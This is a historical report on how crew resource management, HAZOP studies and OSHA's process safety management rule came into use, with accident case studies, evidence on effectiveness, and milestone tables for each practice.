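Captains had traditionally expected little discussion. Young (2025), in *80 Years of Aviation Safety*, cites Ernest Gann, an airline pilot between the late 1930s and the 1950s. As a copilot, Gann was expected to work the landing gear and flaps, keep the log and stay quiet.

In the 1970s NASA researchers interviewed airline pilots about the causes of mishaps. The pilots often mentioned inadequate training in leadership, communication and crew management, not in flying skills. The researchers then examined jet transport accidents between 1968 and 1976 and found more than 60 that involved poor coordination or decisions.

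A simulator study showed how such mistakes build up. NASA had Boeing 747 crews fly from New York towards London, shut down an engine because of an oil problem and choose somewhere to land. One crew had to dump fuel to get down to a safe landing weight. The captain and first officer chose a target weight without consulting the flight engineer, who first calculated that dumping would take four and a half minutes and then corrected this to 12. But the engineer stopped dumping fuel after three minutes. In the half-hour before landing, other people and equipment problems interrupted the engineer 15 times, and nine of the interruptions came from the captain. The simulated aircraft landed about 77,000 pounds too heavy on a short, wet runway. Driskell and Adams report that, of all the crews, those who communicated more and acknowledged what they heard made fewer errors.

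The deadliest accident in aviation history had involved a similar failure. In March 1977 a KLM 747 began its takeoff at Tenerife without clearance while a Pan American 747 was still on the runway. The KLM flight engineer asked whether the other aircraft had cleared the runway, and the captain answered emphatically that it had. The collision killed 583 people. According to Young, participants at NASA's 1979 workshop discussed Tenerife among other examples.

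After the Portland crash, the NTSB listed five earlier accidents, going back to 1972, in which crews had fixated on one problem or failed to get a warning through to the captain. Its *Safety Recommendation A-79-47* asked the FAA only to have its inspectors "urge" airlines to teach participative management to captains and assertiveness to other cockpit crew. The crash added pressure to an existing effort, since the board had heard informally that several airlines were already developing such courses and knew that NASA was working with the industry.

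### Why pilots called it "charm school"

Many of the airlines at the 1979 workshop left committed to developing courses. KLM was already teaching human factors in the late 1970s, using research Elwin Edwards had published in 1972. Sellards writes in *Cockpit Resource Management at USAir* that the airline's programme began in 1979. But *The Evolution of Crew Resource Management Training in Commercial Aviation* (Helmreich, Merritt and Wilhelm, 1999) calls United's 1981 programme the first comprehensive one in the United States.

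United wanted to show pilots that some cockpit behaviors work better than others, so that they would replace their less effective habits (Lawson (1989), in *CRM Concepts in Flight Training and Checking*). The airline hired consultants who trained corporate managers, and modelled the seminar on a business course called the Managerial Grid, in which participants diagnosed their own management style. Other early courses used psychological tests and games that had nothing to do with flying, such as "Lost on the Moon", in which pilots ranked the supplies they would need to survive there.

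Some pilots dismissed the early courses as "charm school" or an attempt to manipulate their personalities. They had a point, because the courses recommended general ways of dealing with people without clearly defining how to behave in a cockpit. A flight engineer might learn to be more assertive, for instance, without learning how to tell a captain that the fuel was running out.

Helmreich and two colleagues at the University of Texas divide the later changes into generations. The generations overlap in time, and some airlines kept using older courses.

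| Generation | Period | What it taught | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | From 1981 | Personal management style | Little connection with flying |
| Second | From about 1986 | Teamwork, briefings, stress and awareness of the situation | Jargon that pilots called "psycho-babble" |
| Third | Early 1990s | Specific skills, use of automation, joint classes with cabin crew | May have diluted the focus on error |
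| Fourth | From 1990 | CRM within technical training and checklists | Procedures could obscure the purpose |
| Fifth | Late 1990s | Avoiding errors, catching them and limiting the damage | No results yet in 1999 |

The name changed from "cockpit" to "crew" resource management with the second generation of courses. NASA and the US Air Force held another workshop in 1986, where many airlines reported on their courses. Working groups there predicted that separate CRM classes would eventually end as CRM became part of ordinary flight training.

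### From advice to a voluntary bargain

In August 1987 a Northwest Airlines crash killed 156 people. Both pilots had taken a general CRM class in 1983, but it lasted only three and a half hours, and in their most recent simulator sessions they had trained as individuals. The NTSB responded in June 1988 with a recommendation on CRM training and implied that adequate training might have prevented the accident.

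In 1989 the FAA published its first advisory circular on CRM, as non-binding guidance. The FAA's *Advanced Qualification Program* (1990) let airlines that joined design training to suit their own operations instead of following the standard rules. In return, they had to give every flight crew CRM and line-oriented flight training (LOFT), build CRM into technical training, analyse the training needs for each type of aircraft, and test crews as teams in a full simulator.

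This attracted large airlines, which had the simulators and training departments to use the freedom. The FAA acknowledged in 1994 that many smaller operators might be unable to do so. By the end of 1995 it estimated that 35% of pilots at airlines under part 121, the rules for larger carriers, were receiving CRM through the programme. Other pilots had taken their airlines' own courses, but nobody seems to have recorded exactly when most pilots had taken a CRM course.

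### The 1995 rule

In December 1994, the FAA proposed requiring CRM training, citing 24 airline accidents over the previous decade with causes related to CRM. The proposal, which also covered other training for commuter airlines, received only 17 comments. One person argued that CRM could not be defined, and that formal training would therefore be counterproductive. Many of the other comments were about the proposed minimums of 12 extra hours of initial training for pilots and eight for flight attendants. United replied that "the notion of programmed hours is bankrupt", and the FAA dropped the minimums, saying it would judge each course by whether it met its objectives.

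The FAA issued the final rule on December 20, 1995, as part of the U.S. Department of Transportation's Commuter Safety Initiative, and it took effect on March 19, 1996. Airlines could not use pilots or flight engineers without initial CRM training after March 19, 1998, or flight attendants or dispatchers without it after March 19, 1999. Helmreich's psychology department at the University of Texas called these phase-in periods excessive. The FAA kept them because more than 160,000 people needed the training, and a shorter deadline would have forced airlines to teach it outside their normal refresher cycle. In June 2024 the FAA removed the expired dates from the regulation but kept the training requirement.

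These are the milestones for CRM at large US airlines:

| Milestone | Event | Date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hazard recognised | NASA interviews and accident analysis | 1970s |
| First working version | KLM's human factors course | Late 1970s |
| First use by a leading firm | USAir's programme, then United's | 1979 and 1981 |
| Shared guidance | FAA advisory circular | 1989 |
| Common practice | Airlines' own courses and the Advanced Qualification Program | 1990s, no exact date |
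| Legal duty | FAA final rule | December 1995 |
| Compliance date | Pilots, then flight attendants and dispatchers | March 1998 and March 1999 |

The rule requiring CRM training came 14 years after United's programme, and pilots had about two more years to complete the training. This was slow for a practice that needed no new equipment. Congress had set the FAA a deadline for TCAS but not for CRM, so the agency could spend years relying on advisory guidance and voluntary adoption.

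The 1995 rule also covered commuter airlines flying aircraft with two pilots or at least ten passenger seats. In January 2011, the FAA extended the training requirement to most charter and other small operators under part 135, with a deadline of March 22, 2013. It had reviewed 268 accidents among these operators and attributed 24 of them, with 83 deaths, directly to ineffective CRM. It estimated that all 26 of the largest operators already gave the training, but only 40 of the 400 medium-sized ones and none of the 1,199 smallest did, so most operators had to introduce it to comply.

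The 2011 rule is stricter about pilots who change employers. A pilot who moves between airlines can carry over initial CRM training from the old employer, but one who joins a part 135 operator must take the new employer's course. The FAA had planned to waive this requirement but changed its mind after the NTSB pointed out how much aircraft and working conditions vary among small operators.

### What the evidence showed

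Helmreich, Chidester and colleagues, who were among the researchers studying CRM most closely, wrote in *How Effective is Cockpit Resource Management Training?* (1990) that the question "remains open", although airlines and armed forces were already spending heavily on courses.

Researchers measured crew members' attitudes with a questionnaire before and after training. In an earlier test, questionnaire scores had correctly classified more than 90% of the crew members whom trained observers rated as good or bad cockpit managers, so the answers had some connection with behaviour. After a course, average attitudes improved on communication, command responsibility and recognising the effects of stress, and most participants found the training useful.

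But some pilots' attitudes worsened after the training, which the researchers called a boomerang effect. Among 1,371 people at one airline, attitudes to communication and to command each worsened in fewer than 3%, but attitudes to stress worsened in 15%. In a US Air Force sample of 882, the figures ranged from 11% to 17%. The effect was concentrated among people whose personality tests had suggested difficulty working with others, so the training may have been least effective for the captains who most needed it.

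At one organisation, evaluators rated crews with CRM training significantly lower than crews without it. The organisation had given its evaluators no guidance on judging CRM, and many of its simulator instructors seemed to disagree with what the seminar taught. The result is weak evidence that training makes crews worse, because the ratings were unreliable, but it suggests that a seminar achieves little if the people who later evaluate pilots ignore or contradict it.

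By 1999 there was better evidence on behaviour. Observers had ridden along on ordinary flights, where the crew faced no penalty for a poor performance. They found that CRM training did change behaviour as intended when it included simulator sessions and regular refreshers. Helmreich and colleagues also reported several disappointments:

- Every airline had a few pilots who rejected CRM, and remedial training did not help much. Colleagues called them "Cowboys" or "Drongos", after an Australian bird.
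- Attitudes slipped over the years after the first course, even among pilots who took refreshers. Possible reasons include weak support from managers and courses stretched to suit too many kinds of staff.
- Courses bought from another airline worked less well than those an airline developed itself, and American courses did much worse abroad. Telling a first officer to challenge the captain may have little effect in a country where people regard questioning a superior as disrespectful.

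When interviewers asked crews what CRM was, the crews typically said it helped them work together better. They had forgotten that its purpose was to reduce errors. The fifth generation of CRM training was meant to restore that purpose by treating error as inevitable and CRM as a way to manage it. Later courses also covered managing threats from outside the crew. Young describes captains and first officers who now discuss the likely dangers of an approach instead of reciting data from a chart.

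None of this establishes that CRM reduced crashes. The FAA's final analysis in 1995 counted only 17 accidents at large airlines from 1984 to 1993 in which poor crew coordination was a probable cause. If training prevented a quarter of such accidents, a standard sample-size calculation shows that a before-and-after study would need about 220 accidents from before training to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At 17 accidents a decade, the period before training alone would have to last about 130 years.

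For its 2011 rule, the FAA compared large airlines' accidents with CRM-related causes in 1988–1997 to those in the next ten years. The rate of these accidents fell by about 12%, and the rate of fatal ones by 25%, but neither change was statistically significant. Many pilots had already taken CRM courses before 1998, which also weakens the comparison.

### Should the FAA have waited for proof?

The FAA's own figures support a case against the mandate. In 1995 the agency estimated that CRM training at large airlines would cost a discounted $230 million over ten years, and that preventing every accident involving poor coordination would be worth $305 million. The training therefore had to prevent more than 75% of those accidents to pay for itself, as the FAA acknowledged. The 25% fall in fatal accidents, which it later treated as an upper bound, is far below that. For commuter airlines the threshold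 was only 4%, because their training cost little and their accident rate was higher. The FAA estimated that the whole rule would bring $579 million in benefits and cost $253 million, but it calculated the benefits by assuming that the CRM training would work perfectly.

But waiting for proof from accident rates would have meant waiting indefinitely. The FAA had evidence that poor coordination contributed to crashes and that good courses changed how crews behaved, so it was reasonable to expect some benefit. The cost was also small in absolute terms. The FAA's estimates come to about $28 million a year after the first round of training, or less than $5 a flight. Large airlines had adopted CRM voluntarily, which suggests that they thought it was worth the money.

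On balance the mandate was a reasonable gamble, though a poor one for large airlines by the FAA's own accounting. The FAA's weaker decision was to set no common measure for evaluating the training. The University of Texas psychologists had asked that every approved programme include an evaluation of its human factors training. The FAA agreed that airlines should assess their courses, but left the details to a non-binding circular. An industry-wide programme of observed flights could have produced evidence within a few years. When the FAA wanted to estimate the benefits for small operators in 2011, it had to go back to counting accidents.

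## How did HAZOP spread through the chemical industry when few laws demanded it by name?

Engineers at Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), a large British manufacturer, developed the hazard and operability study (HAZOP) in the 1960s. Few other firms used it until June 1974, when an explosion at Flixborough, England, killed 28 people. The first public course filled up soon afterwards, a trade association published a guide in 1977, and by the 1980s HAZOP was familiar across the chemical industry. British and European law required firms to identify major hazards but let them choose how.

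### How a HAZOP works

A HAZOP team includes people who know the design and people who will run the plant, with a trained leader and preferably a recorder. The international standard for the method, IEC's *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2001), says that the technique is meant to stimulate the team's imagination in a systematic way. The team works through these steps:

1. Divide the plant's drawings into parts small enough to discuss, such as one pipe between two vessels.
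2. State the design intent of the part, meaning what should happen in it and within what limits.
3. Combine a guide word with a property such as flow, pressure or temperature. "No" and "flow" give the deviation "no flow".
4. Look for realistic causes of the deviation, and work out its consequences as if the existing protection were absent.
5. Record the existing protection and, if it isn't enough, an action for somebody to carry out.

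The other basic guide words are "more", "less", "reverse", "part of", "as well as" (water in the feed, for instance) and "other than" (the wrong material). *Experimental methods in chemical engineering* (Mocellin, De Tommaso and colleagues, 2022) also lists "early", "late", "before" and "after", which suit operations carried out in sequence.

Lihoutech's *Hazard & Operability Studies* uses a cooling system to distinguish a deviation from its cause. Loss of circulation is the deviation, and a failed pump is one possible cause. Starting from the deviation prompts the team to look for other causes too.

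Suppose a pump sends chemical A from a storage tank to a reactor, where it reacts with chemical B and gives off heat. A cooling jacket removes the heat, and the reactor runs at a higher pressure than the tank. Part of the worksheet for this invented feed line might look like this:

| Deviation | Possible cause | Consequence | Existing protection | Action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No flow | The pump fails, or an operator leaves a valve shut | Unreacted B contaminates the product | Low-flow alarm | None |
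| More flow | The control valve sticks open | The reaction outruns the cooling and the reactor could burst | High-temperature alarm and relief valve | Check the relief valve's size; add an automatic pump cut-off |
| Reverse flow | The pump stops while the reactor is under pressure | B flows back and reacts in the storage tank | None | Fit a non-return valve and an automatic shut-off valve |

Most designers would think of too much flow into a reactor, but they could more easily overlook reverse flow, because it causes damage in a tank where no reaction was supposed to happen.

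A HAZOP team's main job is to find problems, and it can leave the solutions to the designers. The IEC calls HAZOP an enhancement to sound design and warns against using it as a substitute for one.

### Two dates for the invention

ICI's new plants were losing money as well as injuring people. According to Crawley's *HAZOP, Yesterday, Today, Tomorrow* (2018), the company was building on a much larger scale in the early 1960s, and one plant took about three years to reach full capacity. ICI abandoned another within six months of starting it up. It also had fatal fires in 1965, 1966 and 1967.

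Ken Gee, a production manager, used critical examination, ICI's technique for questioning management decisions, on the design of a new phenol plant. A team of three met three days a week for four months and found many hazards and operating problems that nobody had foreseen. Trevor Kletz, who became ICI's first technical safety adviser in 1968, called this the first recognisable HAZOP and dated it to 1963. Flavell-While reports in *Trevor Kletz* that Kletz, whom some people credit with the invention, was too busy running existing plants at the time to take much interest.

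Crawley dates the phenol study to 1964 and treats it only as the method's starting point. Crawley dates the full version to 1968, when Ron Fawcett and Frank Mitchell led a trial on a boiler plant, and calls them the "real instigators".

The two accounts differ mostly over what counts as a HAZOP. Flixborough came 11 years after the phenol study but only six after the full method was ready in 1968. The 1968 date is fairer for measuring how fast the method spread, because other firms had no finished method to copy before then. Mocellin and colleagues place the origin in the 1970s, when outsiders began to hear about it.

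### Why other firms did not copy ICI sooner

ICI let Trevor Kletz share safety information outside the company, so secrecy explains little of the delay. Kletz started a safety newsletter in 1968 with about 30 readers. By the mid-1970s it went to about 2,500, including other companies, academics and regulators (Kletz, 2008, *Accidents of the Next 15 Years?*). The Safety and Reliability Society's *In Memory of Trevor Kletz* gives his explanation of why ICI allowed this. ICI felt a moral duty to share information that might prevent accidents, and it got useful information in return. It also knew that the public judged the chemical industry as a whole, as it does the airlines. Finally, safety was expensive, and ICI hoped that its competitors would spend as much on it.

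But people could not learn to run a HAZOP from a newsletter about accidents. The first outside course came in 1974, the first industry guide in 1977, and the first book, by Kletz, in 1983. The method also took a lot of experienced people's time. The phenol study needed about 50 days from each team member.

Many firms probably didn't think they needed HAZOP. Before Flixborough, companies often left safety to elderly foremen, retired army officers and graduates in non-technical subjects, who concentrated on trips, spills and falls (C&I's *Safety first*, 2016). Engineers relied on rules based on past experience, which were a poor guide to new processes and much larger plants. Some hydrocarbon units had grown tenfold in the 20 years before 1975. Kletz recalled that most plant designers were confident they could control the hazards until Flixborough and later disasters proved otherwise.

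### Flixborough

The Nypro plant at Flixborough made an ingredient of nylon. It heated cyclohexane, a flammable liquid, well above its normal boiling point and passed it through six reactors in a row. On March 27, 1974, the fifth reactor leaked, and staff found a crack about two metres long. The managers decided to remove the reactor and join the fourth to the sixth with a temporary pipe.

The plant's mechanical engineer had left earlier that year, and an electrical engineer was coordinating maintenance. *Lessons for Managers and Engineers Today* (Turney, 2024) reports that staff drew the pipe in chalk on the workshop floor and built it in about 30 hours. The pipe had bends because the two reactors were at different heights, so the pressure inside exerted a twisting force on it. Nobody calculated this force or asked the manufacturer of the flexible bellows at each end whether they could withstand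 it. The pipe rested on scaffolding. According to The Chemical Engineer's *Flixborough 50 Years On*, somebody had proposed proper supports, which might have prevented the failure, but nobody installed them.

The plant restarted on April 1 and ran for nearly two months. On June 1, during another restart, the pipe gave way, and the escaping cyclohexane formed a cloud and exploded. Estimates of the release range from 10 to 30 tonnes. The explosion happened on a Saturday, when the main offices were empty, and killed 28 people, 18 of them in the control room. It also badly damaged 1,821 homes and 167 businesses, according to IChemE, Britain's Institution of Chemical Engineers.

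The official Court of Inquiry blamed the temporary pipe, but engineers still dispute what made it fail. At the inquiry, Nypro argued that a fire on a smaller pipe came first (Chemistry World). Another theory is that water mixed with the hot cyclohexane and boiled suddenly. Tests commissioned in 2000 found that this could raise the pressure by almost 4 bar. Under either theory, the temporary pipe was much weaker than the plant around it.

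### Would a HAZOP have caught the temporary pipe?

A good HAZOP probably would have caught the problem with the bellows. The inquiry calculated that they were highly likely to fail at 10.3 to 10.4 bar, but the relief valve would not open until the pressure reached 11 bar. A team considering "more pressure" in the new pipe should have asked what kept the pressure down. They could have relied on the relief valve only if the pipe could withstand 11 bar, so someone would have had to check. The guide words "as well as" might also have led the team to consider water in the cyclohexane.

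But a HAZOP by Nypro's staff might have missed the problem. The inquiry found that none of its senior staff, who were chemical engineers, could recognise "a simple engineering problem" of this kind. They might have written "relief valve" under existing protection and moved on. They also had no engineering drawing to study, although having to produce one might have slowed them enough to call a mechanical engineer. ICI was known at the time for using HAZOP on new plants, so a firm that copied its practice might not have thought to study a temporary repair.

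Turney (2014), in *Flixborough*, is more confident, arguing that following two later recommendations together would almost certainly have prevented the disaster. The first issue of IChemE's *Loss Prevention Bulletin*, published within months of the explosion, recommended thorough HAZOPs for all changes, including minor ones. The inquiry recommended designing modifications to the same standard as the original plant. Turney is probably right, but a competent mechanical engineer would have been more useful at Flixborough than a HAZOP.

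### How the method spread after 1974

H. G. Lawley of ICI described the method in a 1974 paper in *Chemical Engineering Progress*, an American journal. The same year, IChemE offered the first HAZOP course outside ICI, with ICI staff as tutors. The course came shortly after the Flixborough explosion and was fully booked. The Chemical Industries Association, the British trade body, published a guide to HAZOP in 1977.

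ICI's foreign subsidiaries were learning the method too. Its Australian company ran the country's first HAZOPs in 1976, using notes that Kletz had circulated, according to IChemE's *ICI's Chemical Engineers and their Colleagues*. The following year it bought a design for a polypropylene plant and spent about 12 months on the HAZOP. The plant started up without any process problems. An American company that had bought the same design at about the same time decided against a HAZOP. Its plant started up 18 months late and had great difficulty making a saleable product. The comparison covers only two plants, the companies may have differed in other ways, and the history draws heavily on the recollections of former ICI staff. Still, the story would have interested managers who thought of HAZOP only as a safety expense.

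The commercial benefit also helps explain why HAZOP needed a mandate less than airborne collision avoidance did. Unlike the first airline to buy an early collision-avoidance device, a chemical firm could benefit from its first HAZOP even if no competitor ever did one.

HAZOP also spread through contracts. In 1980 ICI's Australian company hired the German engineering firm Linde to build a plant and made HAZOPs a condition of the contract. Linde's engineers took part in the studies and could use what they learned on other projects.

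Oil and gas companies adopted HAZOP for offshore platforms in the late 1970s. In 1984 a study of drilling on the Clyde platform found that a surge of gas could blow out the liquid seal in a device that removes gas from drilling mud, so the designers made the seal deeper. In 2010 gas blew out the seal in a similar device, bought off the shelf, on the Deepwater Horizon rig and escaped into the drilling area. Crawley, who describes both cases, thinks the deeper seal and another change made on Clyde could have limited the damage on Deepwater Horizon.

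The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published the international standard for HAZOP, IEC 61882, in 2001, long after the method was in common use. The standard was a recommendation and included examples from train protection and emergency planning. In it, the IEC rejected the use of the name for looser methods such as "checklist HAZOP", which suggests that some firms had been calling easier methods HAZOPs. A second edition replaced it in 2016 (IEC (2016)).

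These are the milestones for HAZOP in Britain:

| Milestone | Event | Date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hazard recognised | Failed start-ups and fatal fires at ICI | 1960s |
| First working version | Phenol plant study, then the full method | 1963 or 1964, then 1968 |
| First use by a leading firm | Established procedure for new plants at ICI | By 1974 |
| Shared guidance | Outside course, then the industry guide | 1974 and 1977 |
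| Common practice | Widespread use in the chemical industry | 1980s, no exact date |
| Legal duty | Duty to identify major hazards by any suitable method | 1984 |
| Compliance date | None for HAZOP itself | – |

Nine years after the full HAZOP method was developed, the industry had a guide to it, and after about 16 years firms had a legal duty that HAZOP could help them meet.

### Laws that asked for proof

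Parliament passed the Health and Safety at Work Act in July 1974, the month after Flixborough, although the bill was already under way. The act requires employers to protect workers and the public as far as is reasonably practicable. An employer prosecuted for falling short has to prove that it could not reasonably have done more. After the industry's own trade association published a guide to HAZOP, this became harder to prove for a firm that had skipped it.

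The government also set up an Advisory Committee on Major Hazards at the end of 1974. Its work led to rules in 1982 that required sites with large quantities of dangerous substances to notify the authorities.

European law followed a different accident, at a chemical plant near Seveso in northern Italy. On July 10, 1976, a reactor there overheated and released a cloud containing dioxin, a highly toxic chemical. Nobody died immediately, but more than 700 people had to leave their homes, and nearly 200, mostly children, developed a severe skin disease. Local officials and residents did not know at first what the cloud contained.

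In June 1982 the European Community adopted the Seveso Directive, which required manufacturers to be able to prove to the authorities that they had identified their major-accident hazards and taken appropriate safety measures. Those holding the largest quantities of dangerous substances also had to explain to the authorities in writing how a major accident could happen and how they would prevent or control it. Britain put most of this into law in the Control of Industrial Major Accident Hazards Regulations 1984, which required the most hazardous sites to produce a safety report.

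Neither law required a HAZOP. But operators that had to prove they had looked for hazards needed records, and HAZOP worksheets list what the team considered, what protection it found and what it wanted changed. Firms could use another method, as they later could under the 1992 US rule, but they had to persuade an inspector that the method was good enough.

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which enforces these laws, lists HAZOP among the relevant measures in its case summary *Flixborough (Nypro UK) Explosion 1st June 1974*. Regulators could encourage the method this way without requiring it.

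The laws did not start the spread of HAZOP, since the course, the guide and ICI's contracts all came before the directive. It is hard to say how much the laws added, but they probably mattered most to firms that had seen no commercial reason to adopt HAZOP. Taylor writes in *Automated HAZOP revisited* that HAZOP went from a tentative approach in the early 1970s to an almost universally accepted one.

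### Known weaknesses and the replies to them

The quality of a HAZOP depends heavily on the team that carries it out. In the 1980s, according to Crawley, many leaders had only a few days' experience of the method and read out the guide words mechanically. Some recorders did not understand the technology. Teams tried every guide word on every property, even when the combination made no sense, and tired people stopped contributing. Some firms held the study but never finished the resulting actions, so the faults it found could remain in the plant.

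IChemE replied with a best-practice guide in 2000, revised in 2008 and 2015, and with training for leaders and team members. The guide told leaders to choose the meaningful combinations before the meeting, and to give each action a number and an owner so that somebody could follow it up. Crawley adds that when someone raises an eyebrow or slightly shakes their head, the leader should notice and bring them into the discussion. Airlines addressed much the same problem by training junior pilots to speak up.

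Another common failure is holding the study before the design is finished. Feltoe (2013), in *HAZOP Failure*, explains that the guide words then lead the team into unsettled design questions, and the meeting becomes a design review. If the leader prevents this, the team may base its answers on wrong assumptions about how the plant will operate. The solution is to settle the design first, which is difficult when a project is already late.

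HAZOP also began with large plants that run continuously, and early teams often studied batch processes the same way. In a batch process, each step needs its own questions, such as what happens if operators stop halfway. Operators at Seveso had stopped a batch before it was complete and left for the weekend. The 2015 guide shows how to study a written procedure, and in its example the team found that the original procedure was dangerous.

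A more basic objection is that no team can know whether it has found everything. Mocellin and colleagues warn that the formal structure gives people a false sense that the analysis is complete. A team that considers one deviation at a time can also miss an accident in which several small changes combine. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026) criticises the wider tradition of treating accidents as chains of failures and deviations. Engineers have tried since the 1970s to make the search more thorough by automating it, but Taylor, who has used such tools for more than 30 years, reports that they have not replaced the expensive manual method.

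The weakness closest to Flixborough is that a HAZOP describes the plant as it was on the day of the study. Crawley gives the example of an offshore platform where the flow into a water tank had roughly doubled over five years. The level control was unreliable, so the operators had started using the tank's emergency overflow to control the level, and the tank eventually collapsed. Crawley thinks an ordinary HAZOP would probably not have predicted this, though a formal review of the change might have.

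Companies usually control changes through a management-of-change procedure, which requires staff to get changes reviewed before making them, including temporary ones. Turney says the industry now understands this well, yet poorly controlled changes still led to accidents at the Milford Haven refinery in 1994 and at the Humberside refinery, about 20 miles from Flixborough, in 2001.

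## What turned process safety management into US law within eight years of Bhopal?

In 1984 a toxic gas release from a Union Carbide plant at Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. In February 1992 OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, issued its rule on process safety management (PSM). Industry groups had already written down most of its requirements. But OSHA proposed the rule only after an explosion in Texas in October 1989, and Congress then made it hard to weaken.

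### Following one new pump through the system

PSM requires firms to look for hazards, using HAZOP or another method, and adds duties that keep the findings accurate as the plant changes. OSHA's *Process Safety Management* (2000), a booklet for employers and workers, describes how these duties fit together.

Suppose the owner of the hypothetical reactor in the HAZOP example wants a larger feed pump. A new pump with the same specification would be a "replacement in kind", and the plant could install it immediately. A larger pump counts as a change, so the plant must first consider the technical reason for it, its effect on safety, how operating procedures will change, how long the change will last and who has to approve it.

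To judge the effect on safety, the engineers need two sets of existing records. The process safety information gives the safe upper limit for flow into the reactor and the basis for the relief valve's design. The hazard analysis describes what happens if too much of chemical A goes in. Before running the new pump, the engineers can use these records to check whether the relief valve is too small for it.

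The plant then updates its records and procedures and trains the operators and maintenance staff. It must tell the contractors who fit the pump about the fire and toxic hazards nearby, and any welding needs a permit. Before chemicals go back into the line, a pre-startup review confirms that the pump matches the design and the training is finished. After that, maintenance staff inspect and test the pump on a regular schedule.

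If the pump later causes a leak that could have become a catastrophe, a team must start investigating within 48 hours. The company must also audit the plant at least every three years to check whether it is following its own procedures, and must include the new pump when it updates the hazard analysis every five years.

Most of these steps rely on records from another step. If the flow limit on file is ten years out of date, someone who reviews the pump carefully could still reach the wrong answer. A rule like this would have made the managers at Flixborough consider the technical basis for the temporary pipe before installing it, and they had no calculations for it.

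### What OSHA found after Bhopal

At Bhopal, water got into a storage tank of methyl isocyanate and set off a runaway reaction. *The Evolution of Process Safety* (Mannan, Reyes-Valdes and colleagues, 2016) gives estimates of the death toll ranging from 3,000 to 20,000.

Immediately after Bhopal, OSHA investigated American producers and users of the chemical released there. *Process Safety Management of Highly Hazardous Chemicals; Explosives and Blasting Agents* (1992), OSHA's explanation of the final rule, describes the results. OSHA's existing standards on toxic substances dealt mostly with routine, daily exposure, and its standard on flammable liquids concentrated on equipment. None of them covered the precautions needed to prevent a sudden large release. OSHA could still penalise an employer under the general duty clause, a broad legal duty to protect workers from serious hazards, but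 it had to support its case with industry's own standards.

In August 1985 a plant at Institute, West Virginia, released aldicarb oxime and methyl chloride, injuring 135 people but killing no one. OSHA responded with special inspections in a small part of the chemical industry. It concluded that inspectors had to examine how a plant was managed as well as its physical condition. It later extended these inspections to other industries that used dangerous chemicals.

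Congress passed a law in 1986 to help states and towns plan for chemical emergencies. Delaware, New Jersey and California went further and developed laws that required employers to control highly hazardous chemicals. OSHA did not propose a federal rule on preventing large releases until more than five years after Bhopal.

### The practices industry had already written down

The American Institute of Chemical Engineers set up the Center for Chemical Process Safety in 1985 to publish guidance on preventing major accidents. The Chemical Manufacturers Association wrote a report on process safety management for its members. Organization Resources Counselors, an industry consulting group, drafted recommendations and urged OSHA to base a rule on management controls. In 1990 the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's trade association, published Recommended Practice 750, *Management of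 Process Hazards*. A witness from Oryx Energy told OSHA that its proposed rule was similar to this document and that either would make workplaces safer.

OSHA also borrowed heavily for its list of chemicals. Every toxic or reactive chemical on it already appeared on at least one earlier list, such as those of Delaware, New Jersey, the World Bank or the European Seveso Directive. The rule applies only above a threshold quantity of each chemical, and OSHA calculated the thresholds much as Delaware had. For explosive chemicals, the threshold is the amount whose blast would produce a pressure of 2.3 pounds per square inch 100 metres away.

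Oil & Gas Journal's *OSHA Unveils Chemical Process Safety Rules* (1990) reported that many processing plants already followed many of the practices that the proposed rule would make federal law. This helps explain why OSHA took only 19 months to turn its proposal into a final rule.

### Phillips, the budget office and Congress

On October 23, 1989, a valve failure at a Phillips 66 plant near Pasadena, Texas, released flammable gas from a polyethylene reactor. The gas exploded less than 90 seconds later and killed 23 workers, according to Mannan and colleagues. OSHA's 1992 account lists 24 deaths, but its later booklet also lists 23.

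OSHA published its proposed rule on July 17, 1990, less than nine months after the Phillips explosion. Oil & Gas Journal wrote that Phillips prompted OSHA's efforts, while OSHA's account begins with Bhopal. Both explanations are partly right. OSHA could publish a detailed proposal so quickly because it had spent years inspecting plants and collecting advice, but it probably would not have done so in 1990 without Phillips. Another explosion, at an ARCO Chemical plant in Channelview, Texas, killed 17 people twelve days before the proposal came out, but an OSHA official said it had not affected the timing.

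Much of the industry supported the proposal, including ARCO Chemical itself. The steelworkers' union also wanted a rule, arguing that inspectors lacked the tools to prevent catastrophic accidents. Some of the most fundamental objections came from the White House Office of Management and Budget, which said in September 1990 that the benefits were uncertain and the costs might be higher than OSHA thought. It suggested letting each firm use its hazard analysis to decide which of the other duties it needed, and having the rule expire after five years if it did not significantly reduce accidents.

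Two months later, the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990 became law. Congress ordered OSHA to issue a chemical process safety standard within a year and listed 14 elements it had to contain. Most of them were already in OSHA's proposal in some form, so the law barely changed the rule's direction. Its bigger effect was to rule out the budget office's first suggestion, which was to let firms choose among the duties. OSHA replied that Congress had not left it that flexibility. It also rejected the expiry date, partly because the rule would take five years to become fully effective and could expire before then.

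Congress strengthened workers' position by requiring employers to consult them about hazard assessments. The final rule also has a section on employee participation that the proposal lacked.

OSHA missed the one-year deadline by about three months. It had commissioned a study of contract labour in the petrochemical industry because a contractor had been working near the release at Phillips. In September 1991, it reopened the rulemaking record for comments on the results. It published the final rule on February 24, 1992. Most duties took effect that May, and hazard analyses were phased in until May 1997.

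These are the milestones for PSM in the United States:

| Milestone | Event | Date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hazard recognised | Bhopal, then OSHA's review of its own standards | 1984 and 1985 |
| First working version and first use by a leading firm | Programmes at companies such as Air Products | Before the 1992 rule, no exact date |
| Shared guidance | Center for Chemical Process Safety, then Recommended Practice 750 | From 1985, and 1990 |
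| Common practice | Many of the practices in use at processing plants | By 1990, no exact date |
| Legal duty | OSHA's final rule | February 1992 |
| Compliance date | Most duties, then the last hazard analyses | May 1992 and May 1997 |

Process safety management became a legal requirement a little over seven years after Bhopal, and the last compliance date was more than 12 years after it. But the Flixborough explosion had already shown in 1974 what a large release could do. The rule came nearly 18 years after that explosion, and full compliance was due after 23.

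### Why OSHA left the means to the firm

In a report after the special inspections of the 1980s, OSHA had warned that detailed specifications "tend to freeze technology" and might discourage employers from doing more. It recommended performance-based standards instead. The range of plants was another reason for this approach. The rule covers more than 130 toxic and reactive chemicals, and flammable liquids and gases in quantities of 10,000 pounds or more, in places from chemical works to farm product warehouses. OSHA could not have specified the right valves and alarms for every plant, so it relied on each plant's hazard analysis to identify the necessary precautions.

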